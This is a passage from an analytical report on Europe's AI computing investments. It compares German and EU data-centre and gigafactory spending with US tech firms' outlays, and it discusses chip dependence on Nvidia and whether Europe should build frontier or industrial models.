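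The targets also count servers regardless of who owns them. Of the 33 large projects that Greenpeace rated, nine belong to Amazon, Microsoft or Google and two to Schwarz. Germany could therefore meet its 2030 target and still become more dependent on American providers.

The German government wants to loosen the Energy Efficiency Act from January 2027 to speed up the building of data centres. The bill would give operators more time to switch to renewable electricity and ease the rules on reusing waste heat (Stenlund, 2026, *Tyskland planerar att bygga dubbelt så många datacenter*). The government also opened a national register of data centres in August, but it covers only about 300 of an estimated 2,000.

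Local opposition may slow data centre construction more than the act does. In Groß-Gerau, south-west of Frankfurt, the town council rejected a €2.5 billion data centre in 2026 after protests. One of Dröge's proposals could help. She wants large businesses with few employees to pay trade tax partly according to their electricity use, which would bring a town like Dietzenbach much more money than the present division by payroll.

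Daws reported that the declaration of intent Germany signed with Nvidia in October 2026 is about "physical AI", which is AI that controls robots, vehicles and other machines. Such a declaration normally commits neither side to spend anything, but it does show that the government thinks German industry has a chance in this field and wants an American partner there too.

### How the sums compare

Kuhn and Vargas cite an estimate that the five largest technology companies will invest $800 billion in 2026. At the exchange rate DW (2026) used for the gigafactories (€30 billion to $34 billion), this is about €700 billion, or just over €1.9 billion a day. The last column of the table shows how long these firms would take to spend each of the other sums.

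| Project | Sum | Period | What the sum covers | Time the five firms need to spend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telekom and Nvidia, Munich | about €1.25 billion | 2025 to the end of the present expansion | one data centre, in two stages | 16 hours |
| Google in Germany | €5.5 billion | 2026 to 2029 | data centres and offices, perhaps also electricity and training | 3 days |
| Schwarz, Lübbenau | €11 billion | several years | one data centre | 6 days |
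| EU gigafactories | about €30 billion | from 2027, mostly after 2028 | up to seven sites, two-thirds of it private money that the EU hopes to attract | 16 days |
| Five largest technology firms | about €700 billion | 2026 only | all their investment, worldwide | 1 year |

The table makes the European projects look larger than they are relative to the five firms' spending, because it compares sums for several years with a single year's spending. If the EU and its partners spent the €30 billion evenly over five years, they would spend €6 billion a year, less than 1% of what the five firms will invest in 2026. The firms plan to invest $1.1 trillion in 2027.

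However, the American firms build for customers worldwide, including Europeans, and their figure includes warehouses and offices as well as AI. Europe doesn't need to match that figure to run its hospitals and factories on its own machines.

After a summit in Dublin on 13 November 2026, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said the EU needed €500 billion for computing power and its own top AI models, according to trend.at's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026). The five firms would spend that much in about eight and a half months. The EU's money would have to come from private investors and its next budget, and von der Leyen has yet to present her financing proposal.

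A rough calculation suggests that the €30 billion is tight even for the seven gigafactories. It comes to €50,000 for each of the 600,000 chips, half the cost per chip of the first stage in Munich. Larger sites are cheaper per chip, and the Munich expansion is priced lower still. But if costs are closer to those of the first stage, the same number of chips would cost €60 billion.

### What Europe still buys from America

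All three projects depend on American chips, or very probably will. Telekom uses Nvidia's B200 chips and is adding the newer B300. For the gigafactories, the Commission has signed letters of intent with three American companies, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, to help secure supplies, according to european.cloud (2026). Having three possible suppliers gives Europe some bargaining power over prices, but a US export ban could cover them all.

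Dependence on American chips would cause trouble more slowly than dependence on a rented model or cloud service. When the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access in June 2026, customers lost two models within hours. If it stopped chip exports to Germany, the 20,000 chips in Munich would keep working, as an air-gapped cloud would. But Telekom couldn't expand and would fall further behind each year as competitors installed newer chips. Europe would have a few years to react, which is not long enough to build a chip industry.

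Software also ties customers to Nvidia. Most AI programs use CUDA, Nvidia's system for running calculations on its chips, so moving to another maker's chips often means adapting and retesting the code. Telekom also sells the American business software ServiceNow on its own cloud. It says that such products remain American, while the data and most of the operation stay in Germany or Europe.

The Munich data centre resembles Google's Dedicated cloud in that a European company runs American technology on machines it controls. The main difference is that Telekom's customers can bring their own models and software. They depend on Nvidia for the hardware, but no American cloud provider can change their contracts or charge them more.

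### Frontier models or industrial ones?

Europeans disagree about what to do with their computing capacity. Von der Leyen wants Europe to develop its own frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Antonio Krüger, the head of DFKI, would leave those to the United States and China and have Europe train smaller models on its industrial data.

In late 2026 the best models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All are closed, so customers can use them only through their developer or a cloud provider. Other developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns during training, so that anyone with enough chips can run a copy. The best of these open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the best closed ones.

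A delay of some months matters little to many companies. For a pump manufacturer that wants to predict from vibrations when a bearing will fail, its own measurements matter far more than having the world's best model, because no general model has seen them. For reading contracts or writing software, the company could download a good open-weight model, adapt it with its own documents and run it in Munich, where a US government order couldn't switch it off.

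This supports Krüger, but a small model that recognises faulty bearings can't plan a repair, order the part and write to the customer, while AI agents built on large general models increasingly can. Adapting a model also takes skill. Abolhassan said mid-sized companies don't find it easy to pick a foundation model and build an industrial application from it, so Telekom wants to offer advice along with its chips.

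Krüger's approach has a bigger weakness if companies combine it with Chinese models, because they would then rely on Chinese developers to keep publishing them, which is not guaranteed. Dr. Web, the magazine that published Seyfferth's report, wrote on 3 December 2026 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had tied downloads of its strongest models to security checks. Companies can keep the copies they already have, but they will also want newer versions.

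Supporters of European frontier models can take encouragement from the same Chinese developers, who came within months of the leaders even though the US restricts their access to the best chips. A well-run European laboratory might manage something similar for much less than American companies spend. But its model would be roughly as good as one that companies can already download for free, so it would be worth paying for mainly as insurance, in case Europe was cut off from American models and Chinese developers stopped publishing theirs.

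Timing is also a problem, because the first gigafactory is unlikely to be running before late 2028. A European laboratory that waited for it would have to compete with models two years ahead of today's, in a field where a few months already make a difference. Most firms can tolerate being a few months behind, but the lag matters most in cybersecurity, where attackers with the newest models may find flaws that defenders with older ones miss. European defenders will probably continue to need negotiated access to American models for years, whatever Europe builds.

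As long as the best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, it makes more sense for Europe to spend most of its money on using them in industry and less on building a good open model of its own. The case for a European frontier model would be much stronger if the gap grew to several years or the Chinese models were no longer available. Telekom's customers in Munich already do some of both, with Soofi training on the same site where Daimler Truck tests new vehicle functions.
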